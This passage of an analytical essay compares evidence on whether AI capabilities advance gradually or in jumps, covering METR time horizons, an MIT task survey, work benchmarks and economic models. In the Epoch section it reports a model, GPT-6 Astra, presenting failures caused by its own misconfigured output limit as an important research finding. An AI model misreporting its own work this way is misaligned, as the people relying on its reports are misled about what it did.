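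Comparing yearly gains in the log-odds of success avoids the problem. According to the same METR report, the log-odds on its software tasks fall by about 0.6 on average each time task length doubles, and time horizons had doubled about every four months since 2024. Three doublings a year add about 1.8 to the log-odds, more than four times the MIT figure of 0.411. In one year, a success rate of 50% would rise to 86% on METR's tasks but only to 60% on MIT's. So AI improved much faster on METR's tasks, even though the MIT study reports the shorter doubling time.

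### Explaining the gap with METR's slope

Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the slope from METR's data and got −1.08, four times as steep as their own −0.27. They considered several explanations for the difference.

METR's suite includes tasks that take people a few seconds, such as picking out a file by its name, and O\*NET has no tasks that simple. But when the researchers dropped the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope was still −0.99, so these tasks explain very little of the gap.

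The researchers also fitted a separate curve for each model, because combining strong models with weak ones that fail at shorter task lengths could make the curve too flat. With few exceptions, the separate curves were about as flat as the combined one.

This check overlooks that −1.08, on the other side of the comparison, is probably a combined slope too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) fits a separate slope for each model, and those slopes are steeper. It reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies slopes between about −1.8 and −2.3. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) quotes a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which give a slope of −2.3. The slope for GPT-5 was about −1.9, and METR's average of −0.6 per doubling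 equals −2 per tenfold increase.

Pooling the models could easily account for the difference between −2 and −1.08. The models that Kwa and colleagues tested range from GPT-2 (a horizon of 2 seconds) to o3 (110 minutes). If every model had a slope of −2 and the standard deviation of their horizons were a factor of ten, a single curve through all their results would have a slope of about −1.3. The models in the MIT study differ much less in their success rates, so pooling them has little effect. If we compare single models in both studies, METR's curves are about seven times as steep as MIT's, rather than four times.

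#### Errors in the reported times

Workers can only estimate how long a task takes, and random errors in their estimates flatten the curve. Some tasks in the "one week" group really take a day, which raises that group's success rate, while some "one hour" tasks take much longer, which lowers the success rate of that group.

Mertens and colleagues simulated this effect by assuming a true slope of −1.08, adding random errors to the times workers had reported, and estimating the slope again. It flattened to −0.27 only when the median error was a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausibly large.

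However, their simulation adds errors to times that already contain errors. It is more informative to ask how much of the variation in the reported times is real:

measured slope ≈ true slope × (variance of true log times / variance of reported log times)

Error would have to make up three-quarters of the variance in the reported log times to shrink a slope of −1.08 to −0.27. The reported time at the 90th percentile is 50 times the one at the 10th. If the times roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median error would need to be a factor of about 2.4, not 5.5.

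An error of that size is plausible. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) compares METR researchers' estimates of how long tasks take with the times people actually took. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the actual time, which implies a median error of about a factor of two. If the workers in the MIT survey were equally accurate, the true slope would be around −0.5.

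The MIT results may contain such errors. When the researchers compared only tasks within the same occupation, the slope flattened from −0.24 to −0.17. This comparison removes some of the real differences in task length but none of the errors, so errors would flatten the slope, though other differences between occupations could too.

Still, errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. They would have to make up about 87% of the variance to hide a slope of −2, which is hard to reconcile with average times that differ sensibly between fields, from 1.3 hours in healthcare support to 21.3 hours in architecture and engineering. Asking several workers to time the same instance would show how large the errors are.

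#### Long tasks with short answers

Mertens and colleagues think the most important explanation may be that the tasks differ. METR's software tasks usually have a definite right answer, while many office tasks have several acceptable ones.

The field of work can't be the main reason, because computer and mathematical jobs in the MIT survey have a slope of only −0.29, based on 5,755 ratings of tasks that average 20 hours. The format of the tasks may matter more. METR's agents work with tools until they have a result that passes a test. In the MIT survey, a model writes one answer of at most 700 words, however long the task would take a person.

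The instructions GPT-5 was given for writing the scenarios also limited how demanding a long task could be, because a good answer should need no more than three pages. A week-long task within this limit may require a lot of thought from a person, but it doesn't necessarily require more correct steps from a model than an hour-long task does.

METR's results on video were also flat. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR similarly suggested that questions about longer videos probably don't take many more steps to answer. So flat curves aren't specific to realistic office work, and may appear wherever a longer task doesn't require a longer chain of correct steps.

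### Single tasks behind the flat curve

Even if the true curve is flat, it doesn't follow that AI improves gradually at each task. Mertens and colleagues offer a simple model of where the slope comes from. A task that takes a person time T requires N critical steps:

N = N₀ × T^γ

If γ is 1, a task that takes ten times as long needs ten times as many steps. If γ is 0.27, it needs fewer than twice as many. An AI model can complete some number of steps, B, before its first fatal mistake, and it succeeds if B is at least N. B varies randomly from one attempt to another, and σ measures how widely it varies on a logarithmic scale. In this model,

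slope = −γ / σ

Mertens and colleagues attribute differences in slope between job families to γ, meaning that longer tasks add more dependent steps in some fields than in others. But the data determine only the ratio of γ to σ, so differences in σ could also explain the differences in slope. For example, a slope of −0.27 could come from γ = 0.27 and σ = 1, or from γ = 1 and σ = 3.7. They say their empirical results don't depend on this model.

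Here σ includes everything that affects success apart from task length, the field and the model's general ability. Some of this is luck, which changes from one answer to the next. The rest consists of lasting differences between tasks, such as whether a task depends on arithmetic or on knowledge of an obscure regulation. If lasting differences make up most of σ, each task's curve can be steep while the average curve stays flat, by the mixture formula in the theory section.

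A ten-point rise in the average could mean that every task improved by ten points, or that AI became reliable at one more task in ten. The survey can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't follow individual tasks over time. Only five of the 41 models answered each instance, and the survey covers at most two instances of any O\*NET task, so at most ten models attempted a given task, on two different scenarios. One person rated all five answers to an instance, so if all five pass, the task may be easy for AI or the rater may be generous. Testing which kind of rise occurred would require several generations of models to answer the same instances repeatedly, with more than one rater for each answer.

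In METR's suite, tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, accounts for this variation. A reply from METR's side in the discussion below it says that slopes would be steeper if the analysis accounted for both differences in difficulty and noise in human times. If tasks of the same length also vary widely in difficulty in the MIT survey, its average curve is flatter than the curves for single tasks.

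Reading the slope as a count of chained steps is also risky. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) finds that success rates at the end of tasks can reveal what happens partway through only under an extra assumption that links the early part of a long task to shorter tasks. This assumption failed in a controlled test.

Nguyen and Fithian cite the MIT study as a criticism of the time-horizon concept outside software, which is probably the safest way to read the flat curve. The curve shows that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. This is good evidence against a crashing wave in which AI masters one-hour tasks, then one-day tasks, then one-week tasks, but much weaker evidence against waves that depend on something else, such as whether a task requires reading tables correctly.

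#### Broad gains across job families

The best reply to this objection is that progress was also broad when the researchers grouped tasks by type of work instead of length. They compared old and new models on tasks that both had attempted, and the new models improved by similar amounts in most job families. If AI had suddenly mastered, say, most sales work but made no progress in management, this comparison would probably have shown it.

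The study provides evidence against waves that sweep through a whole field, at least between 2023 and 2025. But each job family's result is an average, and the one for management alone covers 6,510 ratings, so these averages could hide many abrupt changes. A jump in a skill that every field uses a little would also raise all the families' results together and look like a tide.

Smaller groups would be more informative, but the survey has too few ratings to compare them reliably. The researchers aim to cover more than 900 occupations, and the current data would average fewer than 70 ratings for each. If half of those were for old models and half for new ones, chance alone would often produce a ten-point difference between the two.

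The data also cover only six quarters. The researchers found that quarterly results stayed close to a steady trend from mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2025. But if bursts occurred in one quarter in twenty, as in the theory section's example, there would be about a three-in-four chance of seeing none in a period that short.

Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) reported that AI won't replace workers en masse, but the study measured the quality of AI output, not employment. MIT Sloan draws the more modest conclusion that gradual progress gives governments, organisations and workers time to prepare. This is reasonable for governments planning for the whole workforce, but less so for workers whose jobs depend on two or three tasks.

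### Noisy and lenient grading

Raters' mistakes can also make AI's success rate seem to fall less with task length than it really does. Suppose raters wrongly accept a quarter of bad answers and wrongly reject a quarter of good ones. If the true success rate fell from 90% on short tasks to 10% on long ones, the survey would show a fall from 70% to 30%. Mertens and colleagues say that noise from imperfect judgments of quality is unlikely to bias their estimates much. That would be true of random errors that average out in a numerical score, but in pass-or-fail grading, random mistakes pull every success rate towards the middle.

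Careless raters don't appear to be the main cause of the curve's flatness. About 40% of the ratings came from people who had failed one attention check. If carelessness flattened the curve much, their slope should have been clearly flatter than that of people who had passed every check, but the two were nearly the same (−0.272 and −0.267, respectively).

The order of the answers made more difference. The slope was −0.36 in the early part of the survey, when raters saw the models in a fixed order, and −0.24 after the researchers randomised the order. They adjusted the early ratings for the fixed order and got an overall slope of −0.26. All of these slopes are far flatter than METR's.

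Careful raters can still miss errors. In the restaurant example, the rater noticed that a weak answer charged two groups $6 each for half a plate of calamari that should have cost them $3 each, which someone who knows restaurants can check in a minute. But nobody can tell that quickly whether a nine-month management programme would produce good managers. If errors are harder to find in answers to long tasks, raters will be more lenient with those answers, and the curve will be too flat.

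Raters may also accept answers that leave part of the task undone. One instance is a request for a training session on new login software, with a quick-reference guide and a short quiz. Mertens and colleagues print, as a good example, an answer that tells the trainer to share links to a guide and a quiz but includes neither. This might satisfy a manager who asked for a plan, but someone would still have to write the guide and quiz before the session.

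Raising the pass mark from 7 to 9 makes the curve slightly flatter, with a slope of −0.21. A generous pass mark alone therefore can't explain why the curve is flat, although errors that raters never notice would affect every score. Human judges also aren't always lenient, since they marked METR's agents much lower than automatic tests did.

A stronger test would have people use the answers. For example, a trainer could run the session and record how many employees could log in afterwards. That would cost far more than a survey, but a sample of a few hundred tasks of different lengths might be enough to tell whether raters are more lenient with longer tasks.

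### Files, tools and other people

Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that self-contained, text-only instances leave out work such as opening and editing files, using other software, and repeated conversations with people.

This format can also change what a task involves. For the O\*NET task of helping students with their coursework outside class, the instance asks for an outline of a 30-minute video call with a student who is revising an essay. A model can pass by writing a sensible outline, although a tutor also has to notice when the student is confused and change the plan. GPT-5 checked instances and was instructed to mark down scenarios that only planned the real work, and raters could reject unrepresentative ones, but the video call outline still appears among the study's examples.

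These omissions could flatten the curve if long jobs involve more searching for information, coordination and recovery from mistakes than short jobs do. A five-minute job such as a bill fits easily into a prompt, but a week-long project usually involves several people, incomplete records and decisions that change halfway through. Putting all the relevant facts into 150 words removes some of this messiness, and messiness made METR's tasks harder for agents.

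The sample may also favour work that is easier for AI. Raters chose which tasks to judge, and the researchers could cover only occupations whose workers use Prolific. In the April version, they warned that hard-to-survey occupations may also be hard to automate, which would make the average success rate too high.

Mertens and colleagues limit their claims to text-based work that language models can plausibly speed up. Mertens told MIT Sloan that many jobs include tasks that language models can't do, so AI is more likely to split the work with people than to eliminate whole occupations.

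But the format also limited the models in some ways. One instance was to write a weekend staff roster for a hotel, with limits on total hours, shift length and rest between shifts. The models had to write it in a single answer, without a spreadsheet to add up the hours or a program to check the rest periods. An agent with those tools could test and correct its roster before submitting it, so it might succeed more often than the survey suggests.

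## Whether gains in one field appear in others

In the MIT survey, newer models beat older ones by similar amounts in most job families. A common factor behind performance on all these tasks would explain this, and people could then treat a breakthrough in another field as a warning about their own. But developers may instead have improved many separate skills over the same period, in which case a leap in mathematics would give an accountant little reason to expect a similar leap in accounting.

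### One scale for models and benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* assumes a common factor and tries to measure it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which fits the same kind of curve to every pair of model and benchmark:

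expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a success rate. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If its capability rises by one unit, its score rises to 73% when α_b is 1 and to 95% when α_b is 3.

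The fit can place models on the same scale even if they didn't all take the same tests. If models A and B both took one benchmark, and B and C both took another, it can compare A with C through B. It can therefore compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, although few tests are both easy enough for the older model and hard enough for the newer one.

Because the method assumes a common factor, a steady rise in the index isn't evidence that one exists. Suppose a model scores 50% on ten equally difficult benchmarks, two of them in mathematics. Its successor scores 88% on those two and still scores 50% on the other eight. A single capability number has to predict the same score on all ten, and the best fit is 58%. Someone who saw only the index would conclude that the successor was slightly better at everything. The evidence about transfer is in the prediction errors, since the predicted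 score is 30 points too low in mathematics and 8 points too high elsewhere.

### Few directions behind 54 benchmarks

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how many separate abilities agent benchmarks measure. They ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, with three attempts at each task. They ran each model in two harnesses, which are programs that give a model its tools and manage its steps.

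The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a table of scores varies most. A single shared factor explained most of the variation, and the choice of harness added one more direction. Many of the benchmarks also ranked the 16 combinations in similar orders. The researchers picked 12 benchmarks, and each of the other 42 had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of those 12.

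Some specialised benchmarks didn't fit the pattern. Scores on FinanceAgent, which tests financial research, and LabBench, which tests biology research skills, were hard to predict from scores on other benchmarks. The difficulty of these tests doesn't explain this, because scores on some hard coding tests were easy to predict.

Even within software, progress has differed by type of work. The best models score close to the maximum on competition-style programming tests and are improving quickly at fixing reported bugs, but they still do badly at making existing programs run faster.

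The models in the study differ greatly in ability, from OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and this alone tends to produce a strong shared factor. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children aged 5 to 15 because older children have bigger feet and know more words. But a child whose feet grow two sizes in a summer won't necessarily learn more words that summer.

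### Correlated scores and separate jumps

The same problem arises with AI. In this invented example, a developer releases five models, and each new release improves at mathematics or contract review, but not both.

| Release | Mathematics | Contract review |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% |
| B | 50% | 20% |
| C | 50% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 50% |
| E | 80% | 80% |

Across the five models, the mathematics and contract review scores have a correlation of 0.79. If the pattern continued for nine releases with smaller steps, the correlation would be 0.93. But the changes from one release to the next have a correlation of −1, because whenever one score jumps, the other stays the same. A lawyer who relied on the correlation of 0.79 would wrongly expect contract review to jump when mathematics did in release B.

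In this example, the lawyer would be right to expect a jump eventually. High correlations between scores are reasonable evidence that models good at one thing will usually be good at others, and that lagging fields tend to catch up. But they are poor evidence of when a field will catch up, which is what someone planning a career or a budget needs to know.

To learn about the timing of gains, researchers have to correlate the changes between successive releases. The Harbor results aren't well suited to this because most of the eight models are larger and smaller versions from about the same period. Each model also appears twice, so the results give at most eight independent points.

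### Similar growth from very different levels

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) tracked nine benchmarks over time. Its figures are now old, but it is still useful for comparing AI progress across fields.

| Field | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | Doubled every 2 to 6 months |
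| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Doubled at a similar rate |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | Doubled about every 20 months |

METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind the leading group. This fits the other figures, since a 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or 23 months at four months per doubling.

We'd expect a common factor to produce parallel growth across fields, but so would a common cause that acts on each field separately, such as developers' increased spending on computing and on training data for almost everything. Either way, fields that grow in parallel from very different levels reach any given standard at different times. If employers adopted AI once its time horizon reached eight hours, a two-year lag in ability would become a two-year lag in automation.

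The lag in computer use may also have a narrow cause. METR cites a finding that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures on one computer-use benchmark. If so, a better clicking tool could produce a large jump in computer-use scores and no change in mathematics scores. But METR also notes that agents did badly on a web benchmark where they could read the page's underlying code, so clicking probably isn't the whole explanation.

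The choice of benchmarks may favour fields where AI is improving quickly. People tend to build benchmarks where they expect AI to improve soon, and the tests are usually cheap to run and score, so developers can easily train on similar tasks. METR pointed out that the set of benchmarks had almost nothing on the main skills of managers and nurses, two of the largest well-paid occupations in the United States.

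### Work that needs judgment

By November 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a person about a working week. Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported this in an update that also covered research tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. In one task, models designed a new AI evaluation. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), didn't consider any of them useful. In another task, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

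METR described evaluation designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Software also improved over that year, but only software reached a level that METR could use. Two verbal grades a year apart are too few to show whether the improvement in design was sudden. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

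Judgment is hard to measure even with many expert ratings. In a benchmark called LMCA, models rate arguments about subjects such as philosophy and decision theory. According to Epoch AI, experts gave 2,140 ratings of 1,461 arguments, or about 1.5 per argument, and a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and theirs. If two experts' ratings of the same arguments had a correlation of 0.6, a model whose ratings matched each argument's true quality would have a correlation of only about 0.77 with a single expert's ratings. Because experts disagree, scores could level off near that point even if models kept improving.

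Time horizons on the work that AI companies give their own models also fell far short of extrapolations from METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that this gap is widening, because the horizon in OpenAI's internal records grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

Naam discusses the objection that some of the assignments in these records may be impossible. If 15% were, a model would have to finish 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so its horizon at that success rate would look very short. But impossible assignments don't easily explain why the gap grew, unless employees also began to give their agents more of them.

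### The mathematics results of 2026

No model solved more than 2% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers, when Epoch introduced it in late 2024. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest version at launch.

AI helped solve two famous open problems in mathematics in the same months. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*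 (November 2026) describes how Alpöge found it with Anthropic's model Claude.

Gains in mathematics look sudden partly because a famous problem is scored as either open or solved, so steady progress towards a proof doesn't show until the last step. Still, FrontierMath scores rose very fast, from under 2% to almost 98% in less than two years. If a strong common factor drove performance across fields, it should have produced large gains in other work as well.

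The headline proofs are a poor basis for this comparison because they used far more computing power than an office would give an ordinary task. They are also successes selected from a larger set of attempts. In October, OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI's unreleased model had received about 4,000 problems, a success rate of about 9%. Mathematicians can benefit from whichever problems the model solves, but an employer usually needs a particular job done.

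GPT-6 Astra is a fairer case because it is a released model with results on both FrontierMath and two broad tests of paid or professional work: the Remote Labor Index and a set of tasks from Epoch's staff.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Human judges count a project as a success if the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. At publication, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

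Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports success rates of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. On 240 projects, these rates would mean about 50 successes for Opus 5.5 or Astra and 99 for Fable 5.2, compared with about 6 at the 2025 rate.

The index rose 38.8 points in 13 months. If the 23 kinds of project were of equal size, each would make up 4.3% of the index, so a gain this large would need successes in at least nine of them. With unequal sizes, fewer could be enough. Success rates for each kind of project would show how evenly the gain was spread.

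The pass mark may make the rise look steeper than the underlying improvement. Suppose a project meets the freelancer's standard only if the agent gets all of several requirements right, and errors are independent. The next table shows how often the agent must get a single requirement right to reach each score.

| Remote Labor Index score | Success on each requirement, if a project has 10 | Success on each requirement, if a project has 20 |
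|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 69% | 83% |
| 21% | 86% | 92% |
| 41.3% | 92% | 96% |

Suppose a project is acceptable only if it meets all 20 of its requirements. An agent that improves from 83% to 96% on each requirement goes from almost never producing acceptable work to doing so on about two projects in five. This improvement could come from moderate gains in many skills at once, but clients would still see a sudden change in what they could hand over to the agent.

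The mix of projects also limits what we can infer from the index about the economy. Many of the projects end in a design, a video or a three-dimensional model, so better tools for producing and inspecting such files could raise scores across several kinds of work at once. The index leaves out work that depends on talking to a client or working in a team, so it provides little information about jobs such as nursing or sales management.

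The evidence on whether gains in mathematics carry over to freelance work is mixed. Models got much better at both in the same year, as a common factor would predict. But Astra solved almost all of FrontierMath and still failed about four in five freelance projects, while Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many projects as Astra. Freelance work therefore requires a good deal that a model's mathematics score doesn't measure.

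### Professional documents

Scores on GDPval, another benchmark of paid work, rose earlier. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work, such as legal briefs, spreadsheets and care plans. Other professionals then compared AI and human results without knowing which was which. In autumn 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human version in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

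In the same autumn, the best AI score was almost 48% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, although both tests compared AI with professionals. GDPval's tasks are usually shorter, and most end in a document, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects involve several kinds of file. When AI seems to have become good at paid work therefore depends heavily on which test someone reads.

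GDPval scores are weak evidence about the effect of the mathematics results. Most of their rise came before September 2026, and a score of 83% leaves at most 17 points for later progress. If AI had made another large advance in producing professional documents that autumn, the scores would barely have shown it.

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a new work benchmark, reports that the best model scored 12% in November on tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. Kan, Megalaa and Patel chose the fields where they expect AI to earn the most, and left out government, real estate and insurance. Because the benchmark is also new and built to be hard, a low first score is weak evidence about whether gains carry over. The change in that score over the next few model releases will be more useful.

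### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch tested AI on tasks its employees do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. In October, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

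Latent.Space describes Astra as clearly ahead of Fable 5.1 on many measures, including FrontierMath. The tie at Epoch is another sign that a lead in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over to general research work.

The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment. In one research project, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs it was studying couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, when its own mistake had caused them. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style.

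Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, since the requirements it meets may be the easier ones. It also doesn't mean Epoch could hand over 65% of its tasks. If a task had 20 requirements and a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it would meet them all about once in 5,500 attempts. With a 95% chance for each, it would meet them all more than a third of the time.

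Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in a single try, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it in daily work. This was probably the trial's most informative result about capability jumps, but the 65% average excludes it. If a benchmark drops tasks as AI masters them, its average can stay nearly flat while AI takes over one task after another.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard. Two of them had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but they still couldn't do the work of one small organisation. However, Epoch's staff research AI, and offices with more routine work might have found more tasks to hand over to the models.

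### Why some gains spread and others don't

Developers train a language model on text from almost every field before they train it for specific tasks. This shared pretraining is the most obvious source of a common factor. A model that gets better at following a long argument can use that skill on contracts as well as proofs. In experiments by Du and colleagues, performance on exams and word problems began to improve at the same level of pretraining loss, which is what shared learning would produce.

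Later training is more selective in what it improves. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success, so developers need a quick and reliable way to recognise success, which mathematics and programming provide. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three measures, which were concentrated in those two fields. A fourth, which tests machine learning problems without outside tools, showed no clear acceleration, although Epoch had little early data for it. Anthropic also finds that models are typically worse at questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof.

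Reinforcement learning on checkable problems could still help elsewhere, for example by teaching a model to test its work before submitting it. But this helps less when the model can't tell good work from bad. Astra's research finding, for example, was mistaken because the model misinterpreted the result of an experiment it had produced.

METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

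#### What more computing adds in each field

The computing power a model uses while working on a task may also make gains uneven. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave models far larger token budgets than usual, which let them work for longer on each task. They tested three generations of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used the same tools and prompts throughout, so their results also show how gains between releases differ by field.

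| Benchmark | Gain from a larger token budget | Effect of newer models on reach | Effect of newer models on reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 11.7 points | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 points | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 1.3 points | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 0.3 points | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.3 points | 0.10 | No clear effect |

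Letting models work longer helped a lot in mathematics and on expert questions but hardly at all in medical conversations, even though the budget there grew from 16,000 tokens to 10 million. Software repair also gained little, but this is weaker evidence that extra time doesn't help, because testers already use large budgets there and the increase was less than twofold. So if a developer makes long computation cheap, performance could jump in mathematics but stay the same in medical advice.

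The gain from repeated attempts also depends on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points when they didn't. An agent working on a mathematical proof can often get this kind of feedback from a proof checker, while an agent writing advice for a patient usually can't get it.

#### New tasks and greater reliability

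The last two columns of the table separate progress in reach from progress in reliability. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts. Reliability is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach. The figures are regression coefficients for each new generation of models, and a larger number means a larger improvement. They aren't average gains in percentage points, because the regressions let the effect vary with task difficulty.

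Reach improved on all five benchmarks and on a set of cybersecurity challenges. Reliability improved on all six except HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models used fewer tokens to solve the tasks within their reach, but only on four of the six.

This pattern supports a common factor, since the same new models did better in every field. But the gains were very uneven. Mathematics had the largest coefficients, and software repair had the smallest coefficient for reach, although developers had worked hard on both. The mathematics figures come from only 12 problems, so their exact size is uncertain.

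A model can begin to solve a task after a modest improvement, so newly solved tasks don't necessarily show a sudden jump in capability. Suppose a task counts as solved when a model succeeds in at least two of five attempts. If the model's success rate per attempt rises from 20% to 40%, its chance of meeting that threshold rises from 26% to 66%. Models may have been improving gradually for some time on many tasks that count as newly solved.

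Gains in reliability can change who does the work at least as much as an AI's first success at a task does, though they attract much less attention. A bookkeeping firm whose AI gets reconciliations right half the time still has to check every one, and may save little. When a later model gets 99% right, the firm can check a sample instead.

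## Economic models: when a local jump changes the whole economy

How much the bookkeeping firm's saving affects the rest of the economy depends on how its work fits with other work. In the simplest economic models, each task adds its own saving to the total, so a jump on one task barely changes the total. In models where tasks depend on one another, the same jump can have almost no effect or transform an industry, depending on which of the connected tasks AI can already do.

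### When savings add up

Economists usually start from a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. It applies to an efficient economy, in which prices reflect costs and resources go where they are most useful. If one industry becomes slightly more productive, total output rises by that gain multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP (the weights Gabaix used for firms). For a single task, the rule becomes

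gain in total output ≈ the task's share of all costs × the fall in its cost

Suppose a task accounts for 0.5% of all costs, and a jump in AI ability makes it 50% cheaper. Total output rises by about 0.25%, which is $75 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. An economy of that size growing at 2% a year adds that much in about six and a half weeks, so someone watching the national figures would probably miss the jump.

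Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI would affect about 4.6% of tasks within ten years and cut their costs by about 14%, which would raise productivity by only 0.66% over the decade. His inputs are now old, since they came from early studies of chatbots and a forecast of how quickly computer vision would become profitable. The same formula would give a 12% gain if AI cut costs by 40% on 30% of tasks.

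With savings that large, however, the approximation becomes unreliable, because it assumes that each task's share of costs stays the same. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019) that the error depends on how those shares change. For example, they compare Walmart with the electricity industry. If the two have similar sales, Hulten's theorem implies that they are equally important, which is right for small changes. But if electricity output fell by half, most other production would stop, and electricity would take up a much larger share of spending.

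The direction of the error depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between inputs when relative prices change. When it is below 1, tasks are complements, and a task that gets cheaper takes up a smaller share of costs. When it is above 1, firms use so much more of the cheaper task that its share grows. The next table shows what happens to a task that starts at 10% of costs as its price halves three times. If its share stayed at 10%, each halving would cut total costs by about 6.7%.

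| Halving of the task's price | Fall in total costs, elasticity 0.5 | Fall in total costs, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| Second | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| Third | 3.1% | 23.5% |

For a task that makes up only 0.5% of costs, the correction is too small to matter. Hulten's theorem is therefore a good approximation for one isolated jump but unreliable after hundreds of them.

### Weak links

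A restaurant with a superb kitchen and no waiters can't serve many customers. When tasks are complementary like this, the scarcest one limits the value of the others. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, total output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task:

Y = 1 / (average of 1/yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the amount of task i, and every yᵢ starts at 1. If AI makes a share s of tasks free, firms can have as much of them as they want, so 1/yᵢ falls to zero for those tasks. If the amounts of the other tasks stay the same, output becomes

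Y = 1 / (1 − s)

If the people who used to do the free tasks can move to the remaining ones and do them equally well, output becomes 1/(1 − s)², shown in the last column of the table.

| Share of tasks that are free | Output, other inputs fixed | Gain from the latest percentage point of tasks | Output if workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.1% | 1.23 |
| 50% | 2 | 2% | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 10% | 100 |
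| 99% | 100 | 100% | 10,000 |

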